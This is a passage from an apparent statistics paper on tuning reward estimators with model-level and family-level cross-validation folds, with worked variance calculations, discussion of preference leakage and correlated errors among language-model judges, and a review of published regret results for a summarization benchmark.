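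For reward estimators, equal weights are the natural choice if the evaluator wants to compare all the models or score new ones, since a new model need not resemble the most popular existing one. Weighting by number of outputs makes sense if the evaluator mainly cares about errors on the outputs that people see. Even then, the counts in the experiment may be a poor guide because they reflect how often the organizers sampled each model, so shares of real usage would be better weights.

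Count weights can also be inefficient when sampling is this uneven. In the example above, the popular model has 71% of the weight, so the loss depends mostly on one offset. With σ² = 0.04 and τ² = 0.0025, count weights give more than twice the minimum variance for comparing similar candidates, while equal weights come within 2% of it. With forty outputs, noise is already the smaller part of each model's squared error, and more outputs from the popular model cannot make up for having only five models. Veroniki and colleagues cite a similar finding that DerSimonian and Laird's method is inefficient when studies differ in size, particularly when τ² is large.

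The weights n/(n + σ²/τ²) are a reasonable compromise. In this example σ²/τ² is 16, so the popular model gets a weight of 0.25 and the others about 0.19 each. A model with only two outputs would get about 0.03 if it joined the same fold. The evaluator would still have to average the folds in proportion to the total weight of their models, or how much each model counts would again depend on which other models are in its fold.

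## When there are too few models: thin counts and example-level folds

An experiment can be too small for model-level tuning because it covers few models, so the loss averages over only a handful of offsets. It can also have thin counts, meaning that each model's average inside the loss comes from only one or two outputs. Jin and Syrgkanis fall back on example-level folds when an experiment has few models, but the main problem in their smallest experiments, which have 20 outputs from a pool of 20 summarizers, is thin counts.

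### Few models

Suppose, as before, that a candidate's offsets follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ², and that every model has enough outputs to make label noise negligible. Each squared offset then has variance 2τ⁴, so the average squared offset over G independent models has a standard error of √(2/G) times τ².

| Models | 4 | 6 | 13 | 20 | 93 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
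| Relative error | 71% | 58% | 39% | 32% | 15% | 10% |

Collecting more outputs per model cannot reduce this error, and heavy-tailed offsets increase it. If the offsets followed a Laplace distribution, the error would be √(5/G), or 112% with four models and 50% with twenty.

With few held-out models, one unusual model can dominate the result. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula that predicts a language model's loss on benchmark answers from its size, its pretraining data and the amount of text it can look up. They trained models of six sizes and held out each size in turn. The error was 33.4% for the smallest size and between 5.3% and 8.0% for the other five, so the average was 11.0% with the smallest size and about 6.5% without it. If they had squared the errors, as the tuning loss does, the smallest size would have contributed about five sixths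 of the total.

With many models, an outlier matters less. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) predicts a language model's parameter count from its accuracy on factual questions, and holds out each of 93 open models in turn. The worst overestimate was seven times the true size, but the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.48.

Tuning is easier than estimating τ² because neighbouring values of λ tend to produce underestimates for the same models, so much of the error cancels when we compare them. Suppose two candidates have typical offsets of 0.050 and 0.055. If their offsets were independent, the better candidate would have the lower loss 57% of the time with four models and 66% with twenty. If the offsets had a correlation of 0.95, those figures would rise to 71% and 91%.

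The next table shows how often the better candidate has the lower loss when the correlation stays at 0.95 and we add label noise with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Models | Unlimited labels per model | Ten labels per model | One label per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71% | 64% | 55% |
| 13 | 85% | 75% | 60% |
| 20 | 91% | 80% | 63% |

Even with twenty models and ten labels per model, cross-validation would pick the worse candidate one time in five, but that mistake does little harm when the candidates are this close.

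### Few outputs per model

In the smallest experiments of Jin and Syrgkanis, a random draw picks one of twenty systems for each of 20 outputs. If the draws are independent, the expected number of systems that appear at all is

20 × (1 − 0.95²⁰) ≈ 12.8

and the expected number that appear exactly once is 20 × 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 7.5.

| Outputs in the experiment | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
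| Expected number of systems | 7.2 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

When a system has only one output, its mean prediction and mean label are that output's prediction and label, so the loss on means is the ordinary squared error. With an offset of 0.05 and noise of 0.2, the expected loss is 0.0425, and noise accounts for 94% of it. With ten outputs, the expected loss falls to 0.0065, and noise accounts for 62%.

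Having few outputs per model can also favour the wrong kind of estimator. A rival with no offset is better than the earlier estimator with an offset of 0.05, but its loss is lower only when models have more than about three outputs on average. At the smallest budget, the average is 1.6.

This problem largely disappears with 200 draws. Each system has ten outputs on average, and fewer than one experiment in a thousand would miss a system.

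An evaluator can avoid some of the waste by shuffling the list of systems and assigning one output to each. Assignment would still be random, and all 20 systems would take part in tuning. Concentrating the 20 labels on fewer systems would not help much. For the two similar candidates above, five labels on each of four systems identify the better candidate 61% of the time, compared with 63% for one label on each of 20 systems. Both figures are low because 20 labels contain little information, however they are distributed.

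### When the procedure switches

When the experiment has too few models for the requested number of model-level folds, the procedure falls back to example-level folds and records which mode it used. Jin and Syrgkanis don't specify the number of folds, which loss applies after the switch, or whether a fold needs more than one model.

`GroupKFold` in scikit-learn keeps all examples from a group in the same fold and requires at least as many groups as folds. Its default is five folds, so an evaluator with four models must set a lower number. `LeaveOneGroupOut` avoids this conflict by making one fold per group.

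How often the fallback would apply at the smallest budget depends heavily on the rule. The table assumes 20 independent draws from twenty systems.

| Rule | Models needed | Experiments that switch |
|---|---|---|
| Five folds, at least one model in each | 5 | About 1 in 20 billion |
| Five folds, at least two models in each | 10 | 0.8% |
| Four folds, at least three models in each | 12 | 17% |
| Five folds, at least three models in each | 15 | 89% |

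The simplest rule counts models and ignores how many outputs each has. With five folds, it would almost never switch to example-level folds, even though most of the models that appear have only one output. A rule that required, say, five models with at least three outputs each would detect thin counts, since only about 1.5 models reach three outputs at this budget.

The simplest rule would trigger in a quite different experiment, such as a live test of only four models with 50 outputs each, even though each model's average is fairly precise.

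### What the switch changes

After the switch to example-level folds, validation no longer tests the estimator on new models. In the live test, five such folds leave 40 outputs from each model for fitting. The recognizer from the earlier example, which predicts a model's average score from its style, starts to beat the content scorer at 13 outputs per model, so the fallback would select the recognizer. That choice is right only for estimating the values of those four models.

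With thin counts, by contrast, the switch would change little. Suppose the evaluator divides 20 outputs from the twenty systems into five random folds. For any held-out output, the chance that the training data contains no other output from the same system is 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. On average the training data contains only 0.8 outputs from that system, too few for an estimator to learn much about its style. The fallback therefore applies where the two kinds of folds differ most, rather than here, where they are nearly the same.

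The switch is likely to lower the selected ridge penalty, because stylistic coefficients now help on the held-out outputs. It is also likely to lower the selected λ, because the experimental data now include other outputs from the models in the validation fold. We can roughly estimate the change in λ by treating the experiment-only and logs-only predictions as estimates of a model's mean score with independent errors, and assuming the logs are off by 0.03. With 40 training outputs from the model, the experimental estimate has an error variance of 0.001, and the earlier formula gives λ = 0.53. With no training outputs from the model, the error in the experimental estimate is the offset of a new model. If that offset is typically 0.05, the error variance is 0.0025 and λ is 0.74.

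The choice of estimator also depends on the loss, which is unstated. In the live test, a fold of 40 outputs contains about ten from each model. That is enough for the rival estimator, which has no offset, to have the lower loss when the loss is computed on means, but the estimator with the 0.05 offset would still have the lower loss on single outputs.

If an evaluator switches to example-level folds but still computes the loss on model means, only what is held out changes. If they also start computing the loss on single outputs, what the loss measures changes too, and they can't tell which change altered the chosen setting.

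### Averages over runs in different modes

Each result in Jin and Syrgkanis is an average over 30 seeds. With five folds and the simplest rule, all 30 would use model-level folds even at the smallest budget. Under the rule that needs 12 models, about five would switch to example-level folds, and the average would combine two tuning methods.

Such a mixture can distort comparisons between budgets. Suppose the average regret is 0.012 with model-level folds and 0.018 with example-level folds, regardless of the experiment's size. The overall average is then 0.013 at 20 labels, where five seeds switch, and 0.012 at 200 labels, where none do. The extra labels would appear to reduce regret by 0.001, but the fallback caused the entire difference. Comparisons between estimators have the same problem, because those with fixed default settings never switch.

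Splitting the results by mode only partly solves this. Seeds switch modes when their draws repeat a few models, so the experiments that switch differ from the rest in more than the folds. Running every seed in both modes would be a cleaner check. The recorded modes show whether that check is necessary, but the published results do not report how many seeds used each mode.

### Alternatives to switching

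The simplest alternative is to use fewer folds. An evaluator with four models can hold out one at a time and still answer the original question. Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, object that when analysts leave out clusters, the structure of the data determines the number of folds. This is a real restriction, but four fits per candidate are manageable.

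When there are enough models to allow a choice of fold size, leaving out one model at a time is usually better than using a few large folds, because the best λ depends on the size of the training set and this keeps it close to full size. With 20 labels, a noise standard deviation of 0.2 and logs that are off by 0.03, the earlier formula gives a best λ of about 0.69 for the final fit. The best λ is 0.71 for training sets that omit one model, 0.74 with five folds and 0.82 with two. No choice of folds improves on √(2/G), because each model supplies only one offset however the evaluator groups them.

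Repeating the random division and averaging the losses removes the effect of any one split. When Yang and colleagues adjusted the job training data only for 1975 earnings and used the same survey group as before, the chosen λ averaged 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2 from the splits alone. The estimated benefit of training varied by $163. When they also resampled the participants, it varied by $721. Removing the variation from splits would reduce that figure only to about $702, so most of the uncertainty comes from the experiment's small size. Repeating the division helps even less with four models, which can be split into two folds of two in only three ways.

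A fixed default avoids tuning noise, but its error depends on how accurate the logs are. With 20 labels for a single mean and the same noise, λ = 0.5 gives an expected squared error of 0.0007 if the logs are off by 0.03, close to the minimum of 0.0006. If the logs are off by 0.2, the error is 0.0105, more than five times the minimum for that bias. A default of 0.5 is therefore reasonable only if the evaluator has reason to think the logs' bias is small, perhaps from an earlier experiment.

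Cross-validation offers some protection against badly biased logs, but it can fail in small experiments. In simulations by Yang and colleagues with 50 trial participants and an extremely large bias, it nearly always chose a λ close to zero, but the few somewhat larger values it chose noticeably raised the average squared error.

Partial pooling changes the fit and can be combined with any folds. The evaluator adds a separate offset for each model to the regression and shrinks it toward zero. For new models the offset is set to zero, which Yuval and Rosset describe as customary for unseen clusters. If the text features explain nothing about a model's average error, the fitted offset is

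n/(n + σ²/τ²) × (the model's average residual)

With σ² = 0.04 and τ² = 0.0025, this keeps 6% of the residual for a model with one output, 38% for a model with ten, and 76% for a model with 50. The offset can absorb differences between models that the regression would otherwise attribute to style.

A model's offset does not always absorb the effects specific to that model. If a stock phrase appears in all of one summarizer's outputs and nowhere else, the phrase and that summarizer's offset are identical predictors, so ridge regression divides the effect between them in inverse proportion to their penalties. The offset's penalty is σ²/τ² = 16, so with a penalty of 1 on the phrase, the phrase gets 94% of the effect. Removing the penalty on the offsets would push the phrase's coefficient to zero. But a model with a single output would then contribute nothing to the text coefficients, because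 its offset would fit that output perfectly. At the smallest budget, this would waste more than a third of the labels.

The evaluator could also keep the example-level folds and add Rabinowicz and Rosset's correction. Yuval and Rosset extend this correction to any fitted function and to common classification losses. They estimate it by simulating new data from a fitted model of the correlations, or by faster approximations.

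In the four-model example, with 40 training outputs per model, the example-level error on single outputs is 0.0410 for the recognizer and 0.0432 for the content scorer. If new models write like the old ones but have independent offsets with a variance of 0.0032, the content scorer's mean squared offset, the correction adds twice that variance to the recognizer's error. This raises the recognizer's error to 0.0474, so the content scorer correctly has the lower error.

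However, the correction requires an estimate of the offset variance, and with four models that estimate has a relative error of 71%. If the offsets are normally distributed, then about 15% of the time the estimate would be too low for the correction to reverse the ranking.

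## Related models on both sides of the split

Model-level folds remove a held-out model's outputs from the training data but keep the outputs of related models. If two summarizers share a base model, training the estimator on one's outputs also exposes it to much of the other's phrasing and many of its typical mistakes. The validation error then estimates the error on new models from families already in the training data. The error will usually be larger on a model from a new family.

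### How a held-out model can be familiar

A held-out model can be related to models in the training data in several ways:

- Same base model, different prompt: the two systems share every weight and differ only in their instructions.
- Fine-tuning lineage: one model starts from the other's weights, or both start from a common ancestor's.
- Distillation: both models learned to imitate the same teacher's outputs, though their own weights may have nothing in common.
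- Shared training data: both learned from largely the same text, such as the same web pages or the same set of instructions.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar scheme to classify links between a model that writes training data and a model that judges outputs. In that scheme, a model inherits from another if it starts from the other's weights or learns from its outputs. Models belong to the same family if they share an architecture and much of their pretraining data. Two models from one provider often have several of these links.

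### What the estimator learns from relatives

The offset of model a can be split into two parts:

bₐ = f + dₐ

Here f is the average offset of the model's family, and dₐ is the part of the offset specific to the model. If offsets have variance τ² and the offsets of any two models in a family have correlation ρ, then f has variance ρτ² and dₐ has variance (1 − ρ)τ². An estimator that picks up the family's style can learn f from any model in the family.

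Suppose six relatives of the held-out model are in the training data, and the estimator fully corrects for their average offset. Leaving label noise aside, the error on the held-out model then has variance

(1 − ρ)τ² × (1 + 1/6)

With typical offsets of 0.05 and ρ = 0.6, this squared error is 0.0012, so the typical error is 0.034. A model from a new family gets no such correction, so its typical error is 0.05. The squared validation error is therefore less than half the squared error on a new family.

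Related models can also change which setting cross-validation selects. In the earlier example, only one summarizer opened with "This article reports", so holding it out left the phrase with a coefficient of zero at any ridge penalty. Suppose instead that eight summarizers built on one base model use the phrase, and that all eight score 0.1 higher than the rest of their text suggests. With six of them in the training data at ten outputs each, the coefficient recovers 98% of the 0.1 at α = 1 and 86% at α = 10. The smaller penalty therefore gives the lower validation error, as it did with example-level folds. If a new family used the same phrase without being more accurate, the estimator with the smaller penalty would overestimate its scores by more.

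The pooling weight shifts too. With logs that are off by 0.03, the best λ falls from the earlier 0.74 for an unfamiliar model to 0.56 for one with six relatives in the experimental training data, because the experiment seems more informative than it would be for a new family. (Relatives in the logs are a separate problem.)

### The families in the summarization benchmark

Four of the twenty summarizers in the study by Jin and Syrgkanis are extractive baselines. The other sixteen each run on one of two Gemma 3 models, so they are closely related to others in the study. Jin and Syrgkanis do not report how the sixteen are divided between the two models, so we assume eight each.

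With five random folds of four, a held-out Gemma summarizer shares its fold with at most three of its seven siblings, so at least four siblings remain in the training data, and 5.9 do on average. These folds therefore never test the estimator on an unfamiliar base model. When an extractive baseline is held out, an average of 2.5 of the other three extractive baselines remain in the training data. All four land in the same fold in only about one in a thousand random divisions.

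It makes sense to group the extractive baselines as one family, although they have no common ancestor, because they all copy text from the article. They are likely to share strengths, such as few invented facts, and weaknesses, such as abrupt transitions. Counting each base model as its own family brings the total to three. One could argue for two, since the Gemma 3 models come from the same developer and generation.

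Three families are too few for five folds, so the evaluator should hold out one family at a time to avoid the switch to example-level folds. With 200 labels spread evenly, holding out a Gemma family leaves 120 for fitting, and holding out the extractive group leaves 160.

Grouping systems by prompt as well as by base model may be useful. If the same eight prompts ran on both base models, each Gemma summarizer would share its base model with seven other summarizers and its prompt with one. When the prompt asks for a single sentence, the summarizer with the same prompt could be more similar to it than those with the same base model. To keep all eight related summarizers out of the fit, the evaluator would drop them along with the held-out one, leaving eleven of the twenty systems.

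### The effective number of models

Shared errors also mean that sixteen related models provide less evidence than sixteen unrelated ones. Suppose G models form families of m members each, with correlation ρ between the offsets of two relatives and no correlation between families. The average offset over all G models is then as variable as an average over

G / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits the same formula to Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling and applies it to panels of language-model judges. For sixteen summarizers in two families of eight, with ρ = 0.6, the effective number is 16/5.2, or about three.

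However, the tuning loss averages squared offsets. If offsets are jointly normal with mean zero, the squared offsets of two related models have correlation ρ², so the formula should use ρ² instead of ρ. The table shows both versions for the sixteen summarizers.

| Correlation ρ between relatives | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number, average offset | 16 | 6.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2 |
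| Effective number, average squared offset | 16 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 2 |

At ρ = 0.6, the average squared offset has a relative error of 66%, compared with 35% for sixteen unrelated models. These figures apply when the estimator has not learned either family's offset, which is the relevant case for new families.

Adding more prompts to the same two base models helps little, because the effective sample size for the average offset stays below 2/ρ, which is 3.3 at ρ = 0.6. Adding one model from an unrelated family would raise the effective sample size by one, provided the evaluator weighted the families well.

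### How much scorers favour particular families

How much this matters in practice depends on how large family offsets are. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald et al., 2026) reports a direct comparison for one scorer, GPT-5. In the experiment, 162 people each used one of three GPT or three Claude models to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. GPT-5 graded the results from 1 to 5, and three people graded 54 submissions for each task as a check.

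| Submissions made with | GPT-5's average grade | Human average grade | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT models | 3.85 | 3.52 | +0.33 |
| Claude models | 3.56 | 3.40 | +0.15 |

(The rounded averages for Claude give a gap of 0.16.) Relative to the human raters, GPT-5 therefore favored GPT submissions over Claude ones by 0.18 points. On a scale from 0 to 1, this would be 0.045, close to the offset of 0.05 used in the examples above.

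The evidence is weak, though. The difference has a p-value of 0.07, which implies a standard error of about 0.1 and a 95% interval from roughly −0.02 to 0.38. Judging from the p-values for the related correlations, the comparison used only about 27 participants per family. The human raters also agreed poorly, with an average correlation of 0.30, and DALL-E 3 generated the images for both families. Much of the GPT gap also appears for Claude. A reward estimator could learn the shared part of the gap from either family, and what it learned would probably apply to a third.

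Li and colleagues provide stronger evidence that a scorer can favour models related to it. They fine-tuned student copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on 30,000 answers from one of three teachers: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. The teachers then judged the students' answers in head-to-head comparisons. Li and colleagues call a teacher's bias towards its own student preference leakage. Their score measures how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds the average of its win rates under both teachers, as a percentage of that average. If both students won 60% of comparisons under their own teacher and 40% under the other teacher, the score would be 20%.

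The score for students of GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% for Mistral students and 27.9% for Qwen students. It was close to zero when the teachers were GPT-4o and Llama, so different teachers do not always produce a visible bias. Li and colleagues then varied the link between the judge and the model that wrote the training data, using Mistral students and the GPT and Gemini judges.

| Link between judge and writer of the training data | Preference leakage score |
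|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same provider, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

Two-step distillation produced almost as much bias as one-step distillation, while sharing only a provider produced little. If reward estimators behave similarly, evaluators should worry more about models that share a teacher than about models that share a provider. The score fell to 5.2% when the students learned from a teacher's preferences between answers instead of imitating its answers.

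Style seems to account for part of the bias. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting had nearly the same effect. A reward estimator built on text features can learn such cues from models related to the student.

Preference leakage can also affect the labels, and then no choice of folds will reveal it. If a Gemma model had graded the summaries in the study by Jin and Syrgkanis and favoured its relatives, the training and validation labels would contain the same bias, and an estimator that reproduced it would look accurate. Detecting the bias requires labels from people or an unrelated judge. Li and colleagues reduced a related measure of bias in GPT-4's verdicts from 17.8 to 7.3 by calibrating them on a separate held-out set.

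### Shared errors between models

Other researchers estimate correlations between models' errors directly, usually for language models acting as judges. Kohli had nine judges from seven families classify how 1,000 pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority vote of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses a panel of judges to check product data for online shops, reports 0.36 for 21 judge configurations, or 2.6 independent judges.

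Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, made ten judges by giving each of five small open models two different prompts. On their main test, the ten counted as 3.5 independent judges. Judges from the same family share a base model and differ only in their prompts. Most of the summarizers in the study by Jin and Syrgkanis are related in the same way.

Only part of this correlation is relevant to family folds. If every model makes the same error, an estimator can learn it from any family, and the correction will still apply to the next one. The relevant quantity is the extra correlation within families. If relatives have correlation w and unrelated models have correlation c, removing the common part leaves

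(w − c) / (1 − c)

The table applies this to the published results. RewardBench and UltraFeedback are collections of paired answers in which one answer is known or judged to be better. Some correlations are calculated from the published averages and differences.

| Study and data | Same family | Different families | After removing the common part |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SynthAVE*, product data | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
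| Hossain and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Kohli, RewardBench | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Hossain and colleagues, RewardBench | 0.14 | 0.21 | −0.10 |

These values are all well below the 0.6 assumed earlier. At 0.29, the sixteen Gemma summarizers would count as 5.3 for the average offset, and at 0.08 they would count as about ten. Kohli's same-family figures come from only two pairs of judges. Hossain and colleagues' ten judges give a positive difference on one dataset and a negative one on the other, so family membership is evidently an unreliable guide to shared errors.

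These studies measure whether two models misjudge the same items, whereas tuning depends on whether an estimator misjudges two models' outputs in the same direction. One base model could give different judgments under two prompts and still write in a very similar style under both. The 0.6 may therefore be about right for some reward estimators, but none of these studies tests that.

How capable two models are can matter more than whether they are related. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different providers (including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5), compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models and 0.07 between leading judges and small open ones. In a regression on 349 models, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that two models gave the same wrong answer more often if they shared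 a provider (by 7 percentage points) or an architecture (by 8 points). More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after accounting for both factors.

Some high error correlations are weaker evidence that models are related than they seem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, so a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, even if their forecasts are otherwise unrelated. Difficult articles can similarly make summarizers' errors correlate.

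### Finding undeclared relatives

Model cards and providers' announcements often give an incomplete account of a model's ancestry. Kim and colleagues found that, on a test of 14,042 questions, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the roughly 3,100 questions both got wrong. The average for pairs of models on this test was 60%, and random guessing would give 33%. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two models, so folds based on declared ancestry would treat them as unrelated.

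When weights are public, comparing them can reveal that one model is a fine-tuned copy of another, since fine-tuning often changes the weights only slightly. The comparison does not reveal distillation, because a student model can start from different weights. It is also usually impossible for hosted models, since their weights are not public.

Outputs are available for every model and can contain traces of a teacher. Li and colleagues trained a small text classifier to tell which of three students, one per teacher, had written an answer. It was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The classifier needed examples from all three students, so this result does not show that it could identify an unknown teacher. The teachers did about as well as chance at recognizing their students' answers, so asking a language model whether two systems seem related is unlikely to work.

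Two capable models can converge on the same answers without any direct link, so similar outputs do not prove common ancestry. This is not a serious drawback for choosing folds, because the evaluator needs to know which models share errors, whatever the reason.

### Folds by ancestry, by similarity, or both

Grouping by declared ancestry is simple, and the evaluator can do it before seeing any scores. The main decision is how broad the families should be. Li and colleagues' results support first grouping models that share base weights or a teacher, then models in the same series. Grouping everything from one provider would use up many models to remove what may be a small overlap.

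Grouping by errors addresses the concern more directly but needs far more labels. With ten labels per model spread over 38 articles, two summarizers have only two or three articles in common, too few to estimate a correlation. Comparing each model's average error does not solve this, because with a noise standard deviation of 0.2 and typical offsets of 0.05, a true correlation of 0.6 between relatives would show up as about 0.23. Groups based on the experiment's labels would also partly reflect chance errors in those labels, and the same errors would affect validation.

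Grouping by outputs avoids both problems. Replay provides each summarizer's summary of every training article without any labels, so the evaluator can compare summaries of the same article and group systems that write alike. The groups depend on the features used for the comparison. For example, a measure dominated by length might put all the short summaries together, whichever base model wrote them. It would make sense to use the estimator's own text features, since it can exploit those.

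When the two groupings disagree, an evaluator can merge any families that the outputs link, as long as enough groups remain. With only three families, running both random model-level folds and family folds is more practical. If both select the same setting, the choice of folds does not matter. If family folds select a larger ridge penalty or a larger λ, the estimator is probably relying on patterns that related models share.

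### When family folds are too pessimistic

Family folds measure the wrong error if the next model will come from a known family. An evaluator comparing fifty new prompts on the same Gemma models will have relatives of every new system in the training data. Random model-level folds reproduce that situation, so they match it better by Rabinowicz and Rosset's criterion. Family folds would discard information about Gemma's style that the final estimator can legitimately use. They would suit the test by Jin and Syrgkanis even less, since it includes no new systems.

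Holding out large families has other costs:

- The fits use less data, which would push λ up even if relatives shared no errors. In the earlier example with logs off by 0.03, the best λ rises from 0.18 for the full 200 labels to 0.27 for 120.
- Holding out all the extractive systems at once forces the kind of extrapolation described earlier, which may overstate the error on the next language model.
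- If the three folds count equally, each extractive system has twice the weight of each Gemma summarizer.

Tuning λ on the wrong folds need not increase the error much. In the example with logs off by 0.03, random folds give λ = 0.56 and family folds give λ = 0.74, ignoring the smaller training sets. Using 0.74 for a model from a known family raises the expected squared error by 12%, and using 0.56 for one from a new family raises it by 15%. For an evaluator who had to pick one of the two values, 0.56 would be better if more than about 62% of future models came from known families.

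An evaluator who expects to score models from both known and new families can weight the two validation errors by the expected share of each and choose the setting with the lowest total. In this benchmark, the estimate of the new-family error will be very imprecise. Even if each family's error were known exactly, an average squared offset over three independent families would have a relative error of 82%. Adding summarizers from other base models would reduce this imprecision more effectively than adding prompts or labels.

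## Held-out models that remain in the logs, and the published results

The procedure of Jin and Syrgkanis withholds only a held-out model's experimental labels. The model's logged outputs and their scores stay in every fit, even if whole families are kept together. This may bias the choice of λ towards the logs. Some of the published results are consistent with such a bias, but others are not.

### What the logs contain about a held-out model

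In the summarization benchmark, the logs and the experiment draw on the same pool of about 760 stored summaries. If 2,000 logged records were drawn uniformly at random from the pool, 93% of the summaries in a held-out fold would also be in the logs with a score. The routing rule selects some systems more often than others, which lowers that share.

These logged scores nearly reveal the held-out labels. Apart from any added noise, the scores and labels both apply one user type's weights to the same stored ratings, and they differ only in how the benchmark picked the user type. By the earlier formula, if a phrase occurs in only one summary, a logs-only fit with α = 1 recovers n/(n + α) of its apparent effect from n copies. That is 72% with 2,000 records, where n averages 2.6, and 96% with 20,000, where n averages 26. This helps in validation but not in the final test, which uses new articles.

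The articles overlap too. The logs hold an average of 53 or 526 records per training article, so a fit to the logs draws on ample evidence about which articles are hard to summarize.

Exact repeats should be rarer outside a benchmark, because most models write a new answer each time, but the held-out model's style and typical mistakes would still be in the logs.

### Why this may pull λ towards the logs

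Jin and Syrgkanis do not discuss this effect, which is inferred here from their procedure. At λ = 1 the estimator is fit only to the logs, which still include the held-out models, so its fit is the same in every fold as in the final refit. At λ = 0 it is fit without any data on the held-out models, although the final refit will have experimental labels for most of them. Validation therefore understates how useful the experiment will be for known models, but does not understate the usefulness of the logs.

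Yang and colleagues also reuse all the observational data in every fold. But they split trial participants at random, so the experimental training data still cover the treatment being validated. The imbalance appears only when an evaluator holds out whole models but uses all the logs in every fold.

To estimate roughly how large the pull could be, suppose typical offsets are 0.05, the noise standard deviation is 0.2 and the logs are off by 0.03. Suppose also that the experiment-only estimator combines what it learns from text with the model's own n labels in the best proportions, giving an error variance of 1/(1/0.0025 + n/0.04).

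| Stage | Experimental labels from the model | Experiment's error variance | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.74 |
| Final fit, 20 labels in total | 1 | 0.0024 | 0.72 |
| Final fit, 200 labels in total | 10 | 0.0015 | 0.63 |
| Final fit, 800 labels in total | 40 | 0.0007 | 0.44 |

With 20 labels, the pull is negligible. With 800, validation would choose a λ of 0.74 where 0.44 would be best.

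The effect should matter mainly when the logs are mildly biased. The held-out labels still come from random assignment, so a large bias is detectable however the folds are chosen. If the logs were biased by 0.2, validation would select λ ≈ 0.06, close to the experiment-only end.

The tie-breaking rule for pooled residuals also leans towards larger λ, but exact ties are probably too rare for this to matter much.

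### Regret in the summarization benchmark

The main comparison covers 48 settings. Excess regret in the table is the percentage by which an estimator's regret exceeds the lowest regret in each setting, averaged across settings.

| Estimator | Average rank of six | Settings in the top three | Excess regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 2.04 | 43 | 4.8% |
| Logs only | 2.83 | 32 | 7.9% |
| Experiment only | 2.90 | 32 | 8.8% |
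| Logs plus a correction | 3.21 | 26 | 7.9% |
| Pooled residuals | 4.40 | 9 | 24.0% |
| Compressed features | 5.62 | 2 | 77.6% |

The pooled estimator, tuned with model-level folds, performs best, but Jin and Syrgkanis caution that its lead in individual settings is small relative to the standard errors.

They also report regret by budget for five of the estimators under the smooth score.

| Estimator | 2,000 logs, 20 labels | 2,000 logs, 200 labels | 20,000 logs, 20 labels | 20,000 logs, 200 labels |
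|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0120 | 0.0120 |
| Logs only | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0123 | 0.0123 |
| Logs plus a correction | 0.0200 | 0.0133 | 0.0133 | 0.0135 |
| Experiment only | 0.0170 | 0.0121 | 0.0140 | 0.0118 |
| Compressed features | 0.0330 | 0.0184 | 0.0365 | 0.0124 |

With ten times as many labels, the pooled estimator's regret is unchanged to four decimal places and stays within 0.0003 of the logs-only estimator's. The experiment-only estimator improves considerably and ends with slightly lower regret than both. A λ stuck near 1 would produce this pattern.

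The gaps at 200 labels are too small to prove this, though. The "experiment only" method does not use the logs, so its regret should not depend on the number of logs. Yet at 20 labels its regret is 0.0170 in one column and 0.0140 in another. Unless the two runs differed in some unreported way, chance alone can move these averages by 0.003, which is several times the pooled estimator's deficit of 0.0002 to 0.0007.

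The results differ under the sharpened score, which makes user types disagree more and so should make self-selection distort the logs more. Average regret over the four budgets rises to 0.0477 for logs only, 0.0423 for the pooled estimator and 0.0376 for experiment only. The pooled estimator still does worse than the experiment alone, but its regret is about halfway between those of the two single sources, so cross-validation evidently gave the experiment some weight when the logs were less reliable.

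That also helps explain the high average rank, because an estimator that matches the better source on one score and is in the middle on the other will seldom rank near the bottom.

### Errors in the model values

The strongest sign of a pull is in the estimates of model values. The table gives their root-mean-square errors with 20,000 logged records, first for the plain average of predictions and then for the doubly robust estimate, which adds the correction from the experiment.

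| Estimator | Plain, 100 labels | Plain, 200 | Plain, 800 | Doubly robust, 100 | Doubly robust, 200 | Doubly robust, 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs only | 0.0479 | 0.0479 | 0.0479 | 0.0459 | 0.0410 | 0.0310 |
| Pooled | 0.0479 | 0.0479 | 0.0479 | 0.0724 | 0.0572 | 0.0325 |
| Compressed features | 0.0226 | 0.0187 | 0.0190 | 0.0749 | 0.0634 | 0.0298 |
| Experiment only | 0.1092 | 0.0809 | 0.0604 | 0.2495 | 0.1528 | 0.0798 |

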